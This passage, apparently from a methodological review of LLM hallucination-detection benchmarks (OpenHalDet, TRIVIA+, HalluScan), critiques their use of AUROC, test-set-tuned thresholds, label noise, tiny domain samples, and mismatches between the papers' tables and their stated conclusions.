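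The three trained classifiers have an advantage here because they learned from labelled answers to other questions in the same dataset. Their results here don't show how well they would do on a new kind of task. Their training and test labels also come from the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, so they could score well partly by learning its mistakes. The judge labels code by reading it alongside a reference solution, without running it.

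Some of the ranking changes are probably noise. HumanEval, one of the two coding datasets, has 164 problems, and the test set is a fifth of them, or about 33 answers. With so few answers, a detector that guesses at random would often have an AUROC below 0.5, yet none of the hundreds of published AUROCs is below 0.5. Perhaps the evaluation code reverses any score that ranks the answers backwards, as may also have happened in the tests by Janiak and colleagues. If so, random guessing would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 on HumanEval, and a user without labels wouldn't know which scores to reverse.

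A shared protocol also doesn't guarantee that each detector runs as intended. For Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy has exactly the same AUROC as perplexity on 13 of the 17 datasets. The entropy score is supposed to average over several sampled answers, but the code uses only the original answer if the samples' probabilities are missing. This fallback ranks answers in the same order as perplexity, so it probably produced the entropy results on those 13 datasets.

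### Long documents and a plain LLM judge

Chen and colleagues start from what a good test set should contain. They list seven properties:

- hallucinations that occurred naturally
- test labels checked by people
- long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradictions of the source and claims it doesn't mention
- answers from several models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 existing datasets that Chen and colleagues reviewed has all seven. The list does not include labels for finer error types, though they mention these as a possible addition.

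Their own dataset, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents, which average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000. Three models wrote the answers: Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model from 2024. To save annotators' time, the researchers kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. About 35% of the resulting answers are unfaithful, but because of this filter, that isn't a natural base rate. The filter probably also favours long answers, since ROUGE penalises length.

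Annotators marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and each answer received the strictest label given to any of its sentences. The task was hard even after training. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was only 0.46. Combining up to six votes per sentence should have corrected many of these mistakes, but some must remain.

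The next table gives recall and then the false positive rate, which is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The judge and SelfCheckGPT both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 87%, 24% | 86%, 20% | 82%, 29% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86%, 12% | 92%, 73% | 73%, 23% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 99%, 0.1% | 70%, 9% | 77%, 30% |

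The fine-tuned model is nearly perfect on HaluEval's planted errors and much worse on the two datasets with natural errors. Chen and colleagues reasonably take this as a warning about deliberately created hallucinations.

SelfCheckGPT's 92% recall on RAGTruth also comes from a best-F1 threshold that flags almost every answer. Its AUROC there is only 0.59, and its F1 of 0.35 is not much better than the 0.30 from flagging every answer.

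On TRIVIA+, the judge has the highest F1 of the three (0.69, against 0.68 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.66 for the fine-tuned model), even though the other two had the advantage of using the thresholds that were best for the test set. The judge only answers yes or no, so it has no threshold to tune, but it did have a carefully written prompt.

The judge's AUPRC on TRIVIA+ needs more caution because it depends on how it is calculated. A yes-or-no judge gives only one point on the precision-recall curve, here 60% precision at 82% recall. Chen and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.74, well above SelfCheckGPT's 0.62. That figure comes from drawing a straight line from the judge's point to 100% precision at zero recall, as if the judge could pick out a few flags that were certain to be right. The averaging method from the first section gives about 0.56, which puts the judge behind SelfCheckGPT.

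Most of the judge's lead in F1 comes from long documents. On documents under 1,000 characters, SelfCheckGPT (0.74) and the fine-tuned model (0.73) beat the judge (0.71). On documents over 5,000 characters, the judge falls to 0.62 and the other two to about 0.5. Some of this drop could reflect a lower base rate among long documents.

### What label noise does to the scores

Chen and colleagues also rescored the detectors on TRIVIA+ using an LLM judge's labels in place of the human ones. The two sets of labels agreed on 75% of answers. One detector was a version of the same judge with three worked examples in its prompt. Its F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.93, although its output hadn't changed, because it made nearly the same mistakes as the judge that supplied the labels. The fine-tuned model had less in common with the judge, and its F1 rose only from 0.66 to 0.71.

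Label noise can also make a detector look worse. Flipping 15% of the human labels at random lowered the F1 of the judge with examples to 0.61. Replacing the labels for 15% of answers with those of annotators who disagreed with the majority gave 0.64 or 0.68, depending on how the researchers picked the disagreements. A published F1 can therefore be too high or too low, and the share of wrong labels isn't enough to tell which.

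Noise in the *training* labels did less damage, lowering the fine-tuned model's F1 from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64 and hardly affecting the judge with examples. Random flips did at least as much harm here as realistic noise, and the results section reports no significant difference between the two, although the paper's introduction says that realistic noise is significantly more harmful.

### Moving a threshold to another domain

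*HalluScan* tested what happens when a threshold chosen on one kind of question is used on another. It ran six detectors on answers from four open-weight models in three domains. The "scientific" questions came from TruthfulQA, the open-domain ones from Natural Questions and the "commonsense" ones from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Average AUROC was 0.67, 0.66 and 0.51 respectively. The table shows F1 in each domain:

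| Threshold chosen on | Commonsense | Open-domain | Scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Open-domain | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Scientific | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

As one would expect, the threshold chosen on the same domain does best in every column. The margin is 0.04 to 0.13. The paper says that open-domain thresholds transfer best, with an average F1 of 0.56 in the other domains, but the table gives 0.49, the lowest of the three.

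None of these numbers is precise, because each domain has only eight questions. If four of a model's eight answers are hallucinated, a detector that scores answers at random has a one in 70 chance of a perfect AUROC, and *HalluScan* reports 72 combinations of detector, model and domain. The entailment model, which had the best average AUROC (0.88), was perfect on TruthfulQA for all four language models, which is unlikely to be luck. But it is meant to compare answers with a source passage, and TruthfulQA doesn't supply one. If it was given the reference answers instead, the task was much easier than real detection.

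*HalluScan* also proposes a composite score for answer quality that combines factual errors, coherence and unsupported claims. The score's correlation with expert ratings was 0.41, so it accounts for about 17% of their variation. If the experts rated 24 answers, which would fit the reported significance level, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.70. The correlation is too weak to use the score in place of expert labels.

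### What AUROC leaves out

A comparison of entity errors with semantic fabrications should report recall for each type at a threshold fixed in advance, along with the false positive rate. None of the three benchmarks does this. *OpenHalDet* gives each response a single label and reports detection performance only as AUROC. The annotators of TRIVIA+ distinguished contradicted sentences from unmentioned ones, but the main results merge them, and every detector except the yes-or-no judges used a threshold tuned on the test set. *HalluScan* comes closest on thresholds, which it describes choosing on validation data, but it reports only F1 for them. It also says it will break errors down into knowledge gaps, reasoning failures and ignored instructions, but gives no figures for these categories.

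Averages of separate AUROCs, like those in *OpenHalDet*, can't show whether a single threshold will work across datasets. If a detector's scores were all 0.3 higher on code than on trivia, its AUROC on each dataset would be the same as without this shift, and so would the average. But a single threshold would flag far more of the correct code than of the correct trivia answers.

AUROC can also hide a complete failure on one type of error. Suppose half of the hallucinations in a test set are invented citations and half are false explanations. One detector looks up citations and scores every invented one above every correct item, but it scores the explanations at random. Another detector is mediocre at both types, and its scores for hallucinations and correct items follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.75. At a false positive rate of 5%, the lookup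 detector catches all of the invented citations and 5% of the false explanations, while the mediocre one catches about 24% of each.
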